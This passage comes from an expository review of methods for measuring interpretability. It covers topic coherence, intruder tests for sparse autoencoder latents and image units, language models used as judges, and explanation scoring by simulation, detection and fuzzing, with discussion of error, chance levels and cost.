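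One cause was specialised vocabulary. People said they knew the words in LDA and ETM topics over 90% of the time, compared with 70% for D-VAE topics. One D-VAE topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". Its NPMI was very high, at 0.56, because the abbreviations constantly appear together, but people gave it an average rating of 1.6. A financial journalist would find it an excellent topic. D-VAE's human scores rose when the team left out people who did not know the words, much as a base64 latent's rating would rise if only programmers rated it. Even after this correction, the automatic scores exaggerated the differences between models.

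People can know every word in a topic and still miss the intruder. One topic, with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker", comes from newspaper property listings. Only 23% of people found its intruder, presumably because "taxes" looks out of place to someone who doesn't know the source. Hoyle and colleagues concluded that the human tasks might need rethinking as well as the coherence formulas.

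These correlations are lower than the 0.9 reported in 2014 partly because the 2014 figure compares averages over whole models, which cancels out most of the errors on individual topics. A fairer comparison is with the 2014 correlations for individual topics, which were 0.64 and 0.74 on ratings, still well above the 0.34 to 0.48 found in 2021. The difference in models probably explains part of the remaining gap. Neural word representations are mathematically close to the co-occurrence statistics behind NPMI, so a neural model can produce topics that score well without helping a reader understand the collection. The problem gets worse when developers also select models by the score.

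Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, tested people who did know the vocabulary. They built 18 topic models from 16,917 philosophy of science articles and paid philosophy students to judge them. Five students did the intrusion task on 330 topics, with four topic words and an intruder of similar frequency. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

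Even with these raters, the automatic score predicted intrusion accuracy poorly. Prouteau and colleagues used $C_V$, a measure related to NPMI that compares the patterns of words that each topic word occurs with. Top2Vec, a model that groups documents by numerical representations of their text, had the highest coherence, at 0.72 to 0.80, and the lowest intrusion accuracy, at 69%. BERTopic, which also groups documents, had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, at 90%. The margins of error for individual models were wide, but the reversal is large, and unfamiliar words are unlikely to explain it.

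The study also measured how similar each intruder was to the topic's own words. People did slightly worse when the similarity was greater (correlation −0.145). Top2Vec came last even though its intruders were fairly dissimilar, which should have made its questions easier. Correcting for similarity changed the models' scores but not their ranking. Anyone comparing two models should check that their intruders are equally hard to find, ideally before collecting answers.

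### Language models as topic judges

Language models offered another way to avoid paying people to judge topics. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT both tasks on the same 300 topics that people had judged in 2021. ChatGPT found 72.2% of the intruders in the intrusion task, and people found 71.2%.

ChatGPT and the people succeeded on different topics, so the match is less close than it looks. The table gives the topic-by-topic correlation between each judge's scores and the human scores, with both collections combined. The last row shows how well groups of people agreed with one another, which is roughly the best a substitute could achieve.

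| Judge | Correlation on intrusion | Correlation on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI, best setting | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| $C_V$, best setting | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Other people | 0.64 | 0.65 |

ChatGPT was clearly better than the formulas at rating topics, and nearly as good as people. On the intrusion task, it was no better than the formulas, even though its average accuracy matched people's. A researcher who compared only the averages would have concluded that it could replace human raters on this task. It could have estimated the average quality of these 300 topics, but it would often have been wrong about which ones were good. ChatGPT in 2023 was also much weaker than current models, so these results are weak evidence of how well a language model would do now.

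Later work has moved away from word lists. Stammbach and colleagues also wanted to choose the number of topics for a collection, and compared 20 models with between 20 and 400 topics. The language model's ratings of the word lists did not help to identify the models that best matched the categories people had given the documents. It did help to have the language model label the ten most probable documents of each topic and to check how often it gave them the same label. So a topic can have a sensible word list and still include the wrong documents.

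Yang, Zhao and colleagues, in *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024), also judged words and documents together, by comparing the topic words that a topic model assigns to a document with keywords that a language model generates for it. Scores based on the language model's keywords correlated only moderately (0.50 to 0.68) with scores based on human keywords.

Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, designed a test closer to how social scientists use topics. Each person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic and writes a label for it. They then rate seven more documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the label, and rank them. A topic does well if people's judgments agree with the topic model's scores for those documents. The researchers recruited at least four people for each of 48 topics, and reported that the best language models were statistically indistinguishable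 from a human annotator on these tasks.

That standard is harder to meet when people agree more with each other. Their agreement about fit, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, averaged between 0.55 and 0.71 for the three models' topics from Wikipedia, but only 0.31 to 0.37 for topics from summaries of US bills. It was 0.80 for reference groups built from Wikipedia's own categories, so people can evidently do the task when the groups are clear. When the groups are vague, a language model can disagree with people quite often and still be as close to them as they are to each other.

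### Sparse word vectors

Researchers also applied the intrusion task to word vectors, which resemble the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders more closely than topics do. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned so that words with similar uses get similar lists. In an ordinary word vector, almost every number is nonzero, and a single position seldom means much on its own. Some researchers therefore built sparse vectors, in which most numbers are zero, hoping that each position would stand for something recognisable.

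The word intrusion task needs little change to work on word vectors. Instead of a topic's most probable words, the researcher takes the words with the highest values in one position and adds a word that has a low value there and a high value in another position. Prouteau and colleagues trace this use of intrusion through three projects. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) studied sparse vectors without negative numbers, so that a position, like a latent, can only add to the whole. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) made sparse vectors that were longer than the originals, just as a dictionary usually has more latents than the layer has neurons. SPINE, by Subramanian and colleagues (2018), is the most similar to current work because it used a sparse autoencoder to turn existing word vectors into sparse ones.

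In all these projects, a word has the same vector in every sentence. "Bank" has the same value in a given position whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. A list of words is therefore a fair way to show what a position represents, although it leaves out lower-ranked words.

### From word lists to latents

Much of this experience applies directly to latents. Paulo and Belrose adapted the task by replacing the top words with examples that activate a latent, and using an intruder that activates other latents. The score has a known chance level, and the task avoids a weakness of the SoLU ratings and the rubric, which required raters to decide how strict to be. Scores are still comparable between dictionaries only if the intruders are equally difficult. A substitute for human raters needs testing on individual latents, because agreement on average can hide the kind of disagreement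 that Stammbach and colleagues found. It also needs testing again on each new type of dictionary, since coherence scores that worked for LDA were much less reliable for neural topic models.

Word lists themselves do not work for latents, because a latent's activation on a word can depend on the text around it. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only when the word refers to a river. Its list of top words would be "bank" repeated five times. Anyone could pick out "piano" as the intruder without knowing that the latent had anything to do with rivers, so the latent would get a perfect score. NPMI would not help either, because the list would contain no pair of different words to score.

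A list of single tokens can also make a latent seem less interpretable than it is. The base64 latent fires on short fragments of letters that look random in a list, and a rater would have little chance of telling them from fragments of some other code. A programmer who saw them within a long unbroken string would recognise them at once. Paulo and Belrose replaced single words with passages of text because many latents in their dictionaries fire on more than one token in a passage, sometimes on several in a row.

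## The view that people should pick out the odd example

People can often recognise a pattern they would struggle to describe. A native speaker notices that a sentence sounds wrong without knowing which rule it breaks, and a reader may see that four passages belong together before finding a word for what they share. Paulo and Belrose think such recognition is enough to make a latent interpretable. In their test, a person has to pick out the odd passage without writing an explanation.

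Their main argument is that a low score is ambiguous. If a language model's explanation of a latent predicts its activations badly, the latent may be meaningless, or the model may have explained a good latent poorly. The score also depends on how many examples the model sees, how the researchers mark the active tokens and how long the explanation can be. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study of two language models by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, varied four aspects of such procedures and found that the scores did not simply reflect stable properties of the latents.

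The definition in the July 2025 preprint required a person to understand a latent's meaning intuitively. The version that Paulo and Belrose published at ICLR 2026 only requires a person to tell activating from non-activating examples, without having to produce an explanation. This is easier to test, since nobody has to establish what the person understood, but also easier to satisfy, because a person might find the right answers without grasping what the latent responds to.

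### How the intruder test works

Paulo and Belrose trained four dictionaries on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model with 135 million parameters. Each dictionary covers one layer and has about 32,000 latents.

Each question contains four passages of 32 tokens, drawn from one decile of a latent's activations, and an intruder of the same length that activates other latents but not this one. The rater sees the five passages as a numbered list and gives the number of the intruder. In the paper's illustration, the latent responds to units of measurement. Its passages include "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat", and the intruder is about a dog out walking.

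Markers surround the tokens on which the latent fires. An intruder without markers would be obvious, so the researchers also mark random tokens in the intruder. The number of tokens they mark is the average number marked in the activating passages, rounded down. A latent's score is the share of intruders that the rater finds, averaged over the deciles. A rater who guesses will be right 20% of the time.

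The intruder has as many marked tokens as the other passages, but their positions are random, which may give raters a clue. Some latents fire on several tokens in a row, while random marks will usually be scattered. If four passages have a marked phrase and the fifth has marks on "of", "the" and half of a surname, a rater could choose the fifth without reading any of the passages. Marking the tokens that activate some other latent would make the intruder look more natural.

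### What people scored

The two authors answered the questions themselves. In the preprint, they found 65% of the intruders on average across 56 latents, and 78% when the passages came from the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The 2026 version has 105 latents and a mean of 64%, with the other figures unchanged. Accuracy was up to 20 points higher in the top decile than in the lowest, but it was well above chance even in the lowest.

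These results come from two people who build sparse dictionaries professionally, and they may have learned something about each latent as they answered questions about it. They mixed the latents so that questions about the same one seldom came close together, but a person who answers 15 questions about a latent still sees 60 passages that activate it, whereas a language model answers each question with no memory of the others.

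Each person answered only 10 to 20 questions per latent, and for some latents as few as eight, so the scores of individual latents are noisy. If a person's true accuracy on a latent is *p* and they answer *n* questions, the standard error of the score is:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If people's true accuracy on a latent is 65% and the test has 10 questions, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. The same latent could easily score 50% on one test and 80% on another. Doubling the number of questions to 20 only reduces the error to 11 points.

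A meaningless latent can also get a good score by chance. Someone who guesses on 10 questions has a 3.3% chance of getting at least five right, so about three of 105 meaningless latents would score 50% or more. Anyone who uses scores to pick out particular latents as interpretable needs many more questions per latent, or a second set of questions to confirm the choice.

The averages are much more trustworthy, because this noise adds only about 1.5 points of error to the mean over 105 latents. The noise also can't explain why so many latents did very well. If every latent had a true accuracy of 65%, only about 9% would score above 80% on ten questions, but a third did.

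Colin and colleagues, whose study of image models is described later in this section, faced the same choice between testing more latents and testing each one more thoroughly. In a pilot with 80 neurons, they estimated the overall average, which was 0.556, from random subsets. The estimate varied by 0.014 when they used 30 neurons, and by 0.028 when they used all 80 but only one image for each, even with ten trials per image. So in the main study they tested as many latents as possible, often with a single trial each. This design is sensible for comparing whole models but provides almost no information about any single latent.

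### Agreement with a second person and with language models

Forty of the SmolLM2 latents had scores from both authors, and the scores correlated at 0.87. This is surprisingly high, because each author answered only three to five questions per latent. Suppose the true accuracies of the latents have a standard deviation of 25 points, which roughly fits the reported spread. If two equally skilled people each answered a separate set of four questions per latent, noise would limit the correlation between their scores to about 0.6. The two authors therefore probably answered the same questions. In that case, the correlation shows that they found the same questions easy, but not that a latent would get a similar score with new questions.

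Paulo and Belrose regard human judgment as the gold standard, and accept a language model as a judge only if its scores correlate strongly with people's. The table shows how closely several automatic scores matched the human intruder scores in the two versions of the paper. In detection and fuzzing, a language model is given a written explanation of the latent and uses it to decide whether a passage activates the latent (detection) or whether the marked tokens do (fuzzing).

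| Automatic score | Correlation with people, 2025 (56 latents) | Correlation with people, 2026 (105 latents) |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Intruder test, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Intruder test, QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.48 |
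| Embedding score | 0.48 | 0.78 |

Claude's rank correlation with the human scores for 2025 is 0.85. Even a perfect substitute for people would fall short of 1, because the human scores are noisy. With about 15 questions per latent for people and 50 for Claude, the highest correlation to expect is roughly 0.9, so Claude came close. But Claude agreed much better with one of the two people (0.86) than with the other (0.69) on the 40 latents that both had judged.

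People usually scored higher than the language models. Paulo and Belrose found this encouraging because it suggests that the models were not using convoluted patterns that people cannot see. People may also have scored higher because they remembered earlier questions about the same latent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and a current model might well outscore people by finding intruders they miss. Researchers would then need to check the correlation between model and human scores again.

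The embedding score is an alternative that takes less compute. A small model turns each passage into a vector, and a latent scores well if its activating passages are closer to each other than to other passages. The preprint's correlation of 0.48 was poor, probably because off-the-shelf models are not trained to interpret the markers. For the 2026 version, the researchers used a larger embedding model, which reached a correlation of 0.42 without training on the task and 0.78 with it.

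The improvement makes possible a score that takes little compute, but it complicates the argument against relying on explanations. The researchers trained the embedding model on about 300 latents from another dictionary, chosen because they scored well on both fuzzing and detection. The new embedding score correlates more strongly with fuzzing (0.87) than with the human results. Fuzzing depends on a written explanation, yet it now predicts the human results as well as most of the language models do on the intruder test. So in these dictionaries, a language model can describe most of the latents that people can recognise. The two measures could still differ greatly on the minority of latents that the argument is about.

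### Latents with more than one meaning

A latent does not need a single meaning to do well on the intruder test. For example, a latent might fire equally often on recipes and on football reports. One time in eight, all four activating passages have the same subject, and the intruder is obvious. Three times in eight, there are two of each, and the intruder is the only passage without a partner. Half of the time, three passages have one subject and one has the other, so the rater sees two odd passages and has to guess between them. A careful rater would find the intruder 75% of the time, which is higher than the average score for SmolLM2 latents.

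The standard test doesn't detect when a latent's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. For example, a latent might fire strongly on recipes and weakly on football. Because all four passages come from the same decile, they always match, and the latent can get a perfect score in every decile.

Paulo and Belrose ran a variant of the test that can detect this. All five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile, and the rater has to find it. If a latent had one meaning and were either on or off, the deciles would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%. If a latent measured a degree of something, such as how angry a text is, distant deciles would be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. Accuracy should also be the same whether the odd passage activates the latent more strongly or more weakly than the other four.

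Llama 3.1 70B took this test on 3,700 latents. When four passages came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, it found the odd one 51% of the time. In the opposite case, with one strong passage among four weak ones, it was right about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It almost never did better than chance when most of the passages were weak.

A score below chance means that the model was systematically picking wrong answers. Weakly activating passages often have little in common, so one of them probably looked odder than the strong passage, which was the clearest example of the latent's pattern. The researchers concluded that most latents cannot be both on-or-off and limited to one meaning. They also found no clear evidence of latents that measure a degree. No people took this version of the test, but it would be worth giving it to them because they may notice differences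 in strength that Llama missed.

They also found that the most interpretable latents stay above 75% even when activations are weak. This is partly to be expected, because they grouped latents by their average over all deciles, and a latent can hardly average more than 80% if it does badly in many of them.

### Forced-choice tests with images

Researchers had been running similar tests on image models for several years. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activate a unit of an image-recognition network and images that barely activate it. They then asked people which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly, so random guessing would be right half the time.

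The team tested whether synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, explain the unit well. In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly between two new photographs 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images, and 92% after seeing ordinary photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to chance, so the new photographs alone did not reveal the answer.

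In a further experiment with 23 people, experts on such networks did not differ significantly from laypeople. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to recruit raters cheaply, though a group this small could miss a modest difference. The result may also not carry over to latents that require specialised knowledge, such as the base64 one. People did better with more reference images, scoring 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs, compared with 73% with a single strongly activating one.

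Borowski and colleagues designed the task to be as easy as possible. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations, so 92% is an upper limit on how well people can predict the unit, and photographs with similar activations would be much harder to tell apart. The researchers also said they were often surprised that people had found the right image. Paulo and Belrose would expect this if people can recognise patterns they cannot describe, but people might equally have found a clue that had little to do with the unit.

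*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same kind of test to compare nine models, with 80 units from each. Neither larger models nor larger training sets led to more interpretable units, and the newest models seemed less interpretable than older ones.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed that people can do better than chance on this test without understanding the unit. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it, and kept the weakly activating ones. If the weakly activating images all show corn, a person can rule out the new photograph of corn and choose the other. People were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, an older network (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%), and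 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (51.3–55.9%). Both figures are significantly above the 50% expected by chance.

The difference between the two baselines matters when researchers compare models. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtracted the baselines and found the reverse order, with ViT-B/32 about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23. However, the reversal depends on correcting the scores by subtraction. Another common correction divides each gain by the largest possible gain, because a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve, and this gives about 57% for both models. It is safest to conclude that the original three-point difference did not show that either model was more interpretable.

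Paulo and Belrose's test has no weakly activating examples, so people cannot rule out answers in exactly this way. But a similar control would show whether people can identify the intruder from the markers alone. Researchers could replace the four activating passages with unrelated ones, keep the markers in the same positions, and check whether people still find the intruder more than 20% of the time.

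### Pointing to a latent and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that don't require people to rule out wrong answers, and used them on latents from six vision transformers. In both tasks, people study nine photographs that strongly activate a latent, heatmaps showing where it fires, and a synthetic image. In the localizability task, they then click on the part of a new photograph where they think the latent will fire. In the other task, they describe the latent in their own words. Colin and colleagues called this nameability in an earlier version of the paper and semanticity in the later one.

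The score for a click depends on how strongly the latent responds at that spot compared with the rest of the photograph. If *p* is the share of the photograph with a weaker response than the clicked spot, and $p_\mu$ is the share with a response below the photograph's average, the score is:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

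Suppose 70% of a photograph has a below-average response, so $p_\mu$ = 0.70. A click on a spot stronger than 91% of the photograph scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30, or 0.85. Random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5$p_\mu$ under this formula, which is 0.40 in this example. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level for every latent, and the earlier version of their paper claimed that random clicks would average 0.5. Latents that fire on a small area usually have a higher $p_\mu$, so random clicks on them score lower. Scores are therefore not quite comparable between latents that fire on small and large areas.

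The study scored people's descriptions of latents for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how closely a description matches the image regions where the latent fires most strongly, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. It ranged from about 0.13 to 0.35, with chance at 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent are. The study used 13,400 responses from 377 people who had passed its quality checks.

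| Model | Training | Localizability (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

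The four models that learned without class labels all did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. On localizability, DINOv3 and CLIP were almost level with the smaller ViT-S. The researchers chose latents that were important to the models' classifications, so the results may not hold for whole dictionaries.

People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, although DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement. The differences in confidence were small, but this mismatch is a good reason to test what people can do with a latent instead of asking whether they understand it.

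The study also offers evidence on whether an interpretable latent needs a description. Across the six models, localizability correlated at 0.84 with plausibility and at 0.82 with agreement, so models whose latents people could locate also tended to have latents that people could describe. But correlations between six averages are weak evidence, and they can hide disagreement about individual latents, as they did with topics. Colin and colleagues show examples of latents that people could locate but not describe well, and others that people could describe well but not locate. Counting such latents would help settle whether a test without words finds many interpretable latents that explanations miss.

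Latents that fire on small, compact areas were easier to interpret. Across the six models, compactness correlated at 0.91 with localizability and at 0.99 with plausibility. The uneven chance level in the click score is unlikely to be the cause, because it lowers the scores of compact latents. But with so few models, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

### Intruders that are too easy

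The most serious objection to the intruder test is that people can often find the intruder by topic alone. If four passages come from contracts and the fifth is a recipe, people can pick out the recipe without knowing which words in contracts activate the latent, or why most contracts do not activate it.

The problem can be severe. Suppose a latent is active in 1% of passages, all of them legal, and 5% of all passages are legal. The latent is then active in only one in five legal passages. An intruder chosen at random from the passages where the latent is inactive has only about a 4% chance of being legal. A person who knows only that the latent has something to do with law will therefore find the intruder about 97% of the time, but if they predict that the latent is active in every legal passage, they will be wrong about four out of five legal passages.

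Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence of this problem in a model that predicts protein structure. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the researchers marked the amino acids on which each latent fired. Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than a person, then had to find the intruder among five stretches of protein.

Claude found 34.3% of the intruders over 5,640 trials, while a simple rule that compared only the types of amino acid marked in each stretch found 36.3%. Claude was right at least half of the time on 17 latents, and so was the rule on 16 of them. Claude could also have used the names of the proteins and notes on their functions, but most of its success required only noticing which amino acids were marked.

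Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that the amino acid a latent prefers is a real and useful fact about it, but some of their latents were more selective. One fires on the amino acid histidine almost only where it begins the sequence His-Arg-Asp. A judge who noticed only that the marked amino acids were histidines could give this latent a high score without understanding it. The researchers therefore recommend intruders with the same marked amino acid as the other examples.

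The same approach would work for text. For the latent that fires on "bank" only when the word refers to a river, the intruder could be a passage about a financial bank with the word "bank" marked. People would then have to notice what the word means to find the intruder. For the legal latent, the intruder could be a contract that does not activate it.

But harder intruders make low scores more difficult to interpret. The histidine latent fires on only 9 of the 23 His-Arg-Asp sequences in the data. If one of the other 14 were the intruder, even a biologist who understood the latent perfectly could not pick it out. The score would be low because the latent misses some of these sequences, rather than because its pattern is hard to recognise. Reporting scores for random and matched intruders separately would help. If a latent does well only with random intruders, people can recognise its topic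 but cannot tell when it will fire within that topic.

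## The view that a good explanation should predict the activations

Someone shown four contracts that activate a latent and a recipe that doesn't may pick out the recipe without knowing which other contracts would activate the latent. A stricter test is to write a description of what activates the latent and check whether it predicts the latent's activations on new text. On this view, a latent is interpretable if a short description passes this test.

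The main attraction of this view is that a prediction can turn out to be wrong. When a rater reads ten snippets and sees a theme in them, the theme is untested until somebody tries it on other snippets. Another reason is that many people rely on descriptions in practice. A visitor who finds a latent on Neuronpedia by its machine-written label will be misled if the label is wrong, even if the latent would be clear to an expert who studied the whole page.

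Language models can also run this check on far more units than people can. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Quick scoring also helps researchers improve the explanations. The OpenAI team reported higher scores after asking GPT-4 to propose counterexamples and revise its explanations.

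### Simulation

Bills and colleagues scored explanations by simulation. An explainer model sees passages with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation. A simulator model then reads the explanation and some passages without activations, and predicts the activation on each token from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$:

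$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The sums run over every token in every test passage, and the bars mark averages. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score 0 on average. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

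The test passages are a mixture of the unit's top-activating examples and random text. Random text alone would be nearly useless for most latents, because one that fires on 1 token in 10,000 will not fire in almost any sample of a few hundred tokens. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe the mixture as a way to reduce noise that takes little compute but biases the score towards the strongest activations.

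Most of the neurons had explanations that scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of those neurons as not very interesting.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that, for a latent that is nearly always off, it is most important to predict whether it is active at all. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that sorts text into activating and non-activating. Detection tests this classifier on whole passages, and fuzzing tests it on marked tokens.

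Researchers often report both scores as balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of positive items accepted} + \text{share of negative items rejected}\right)$$

The positive items are activating passages in detection and correctly marked passages in fuzzing. A judge that guesses, or gives the same answer every time, scores 50%.

For detection, EleutherAI originally drew five activating passages from each decile of a latent's activations, plus twenty random passages that did not activate it. For fuzzing, it took seven activating passages from each decile and marked the right tokens in five and random other tokens in two. The judge model was very poor at noticing the wrong marks, which worried the researchers because random marks should be easy to reject.

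The two scores can differ substantially for the same explanation. For example, the earlier latent fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers. If its explanation is just "the word 'bank'", a judge can score perfectly on fuzzing, since the right marks are always on "bank" and the wrong ones are not. On detection, the judge will wrongly accept any passage about a financial bank. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores for this reason.

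### One latent scored both ways

EleutherAI discusses a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose, with invented numbers, that its activation on "stop" is 8 in "Please don't stop now" and 6 in "We won't stop here". Its activation is 0 on every other word in those passages and on every word in "The bus stop moved" and "She closed the window". Suppose also that each word is one token, and that the simulator predicts 10 wherever the explanation applies and 0 elsewhere.

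If the explanation is "the word 'stop'", the simulator predicts 10 on three of the 16 tokens. The correlation is 113.75 / √(87.75 × 243.75), or 0.78. On detection, the judge accepts both activating passages but wrongly accepts the one about the bus stop too, so its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + ½), or 75%. The last two columns of the table show the results when a passage without the word "stop" replaces the one about the bus stop.

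| Explanation | Simulation | Detection | Simulation, no bus stop | Detection, no bus stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" anywhere | 0.78 | 75% | 0.99 | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.79 | 75% | 0.79 | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

When the test includes the bus stop, the overly broad explanation does about as badly as the overly narrow one, but without it the broad explanation does as well as the correct one. Random text rarely contains the one word that would show an explanation is too broad, so tests with random negatives favour overly broad explanations. EleutherAI tried choosing negatives from passages that activate similar latents instead, but considered the results too preliminary for its main findings.

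### The rubric that Claude applied

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues instead asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a description of a latent matched a passage on which the latent fired. A passage scored 0 if the description was irrelevant to it, 1 if the connection was vague or the concept appeared only outside the highlighted text, 2 if the description loosely fitted the highlighted text, and 3 if it fitted cleanly.

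The rubric gives partial credit, so it can show how a latent's meaning blurs as its activation weakens. But Claude rated only passages on which the latent fired, so this rubric, like Anthropic's earlier one, doesn't count passages that fit the description but don't activate the latent. It also has no fixed chance level, though researchers could estimate one by having Claude rate the same passages against descriptions of other latents.

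### How SAEBench scores a latent

The interpretability score in *SAEBench* is a version of detection, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which applied it to 90 autoencoders, sets out the steps:

1. Collect 29 passages of 21 tokens for each latent: 12 centred on its strongest activations, 7 drawn with a probability proportional to activation, and 10 drawn at random.
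2. Show a language model 10 of the strongest passages and 5 of the weighted ones, with brackets around the active tokens, and have it write a short description.
3. Give the judge the description and the other 14 passages in random order, without brackets, and ask which ones activate the latent. Two are among the strongest, two are weighted and ten are random.
4. Score the latent by the share of the 14 passages that the judge gets right. A passage counts as activating if any token exceeds 1% of the latent's maximum activation.

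This is ordinary accuracy, so its chance level is not 50%. A rare latent will be inactive on all ten random passages, so a judge that always answers "no" will be right on 10 of the 14 passages, or 71%.

A judge that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14 answers right, so typical scores are less impressive than they look. The average of 0.839 that Chanin measured for one autoencoder is equivalent to 11.7 correct answers. That average is also ambiguous because it doesn't show which kind of passage the judge got wrong. If all the errors were on activating passages, the judge found fewer than half of them, and its balanced accuracy was 72%. If all the errors were on random passages, it found every activating passage, and its balanced accuracy was 89%. Reporting the two error rates separately would remove the ambiguity with no extra work.

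The base rate also varies between latents. If a latent fires on 1% of tokens and its activations are spread evenly through the text, about 19% of random passages will contain an activation, and always answering "no" will be right 58% of the time. If the latent fires on 5% of tokens, always answering "no" will be right 24% of the time. The same score can therefore mean different things for rare and common latents.

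### What the scores cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents, with 100 passages for each:

| Score | Input tokens per latent | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

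Simulating all tokens at once requires the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens in its own prompt, which companies selling access to the leading closed models do not provide. A researcher using Claude would therefore have had to simulate token by token, at about 35 times the cost of fuzzing. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million latents cost $125 by detection or fuzzing, with GPT-4o mini and five passages per latent, compared with $4,700 by simulation.

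The token counts are still useful, though the dollar figures go out of date quickly. Fuzzing 100,000 latents takes about 2 billion input tokens, which would cost about $200 at $0.10 per million tokens.

Researchers can also run an open model on their own hardware. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) simulated 11,590 passages with Llama 3.1 8B in 2 hours and 10 minutes on one H200 graphics processor. At that speed, a million latents with ten passages each would take about 1,900 processor hours. The processor ran at less than 5% of capacity, so better code could reduce the time a lot. The *SAEBench* score is quick because it covers only a sample of latents. In the study of 90 autoencoders, it took 8 to 12 minutes per autoencoder on two processors.

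### High scores without the explanation

The way researchers build test items can give away the answers. Chen examined fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random latents in GPT-2 small. The activating passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the explanation or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9%. The language models that did the original scoring reached 83.8%.

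Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. But a rule that only counted the marks reached 96.9%, and it depends less on this reconstruction.

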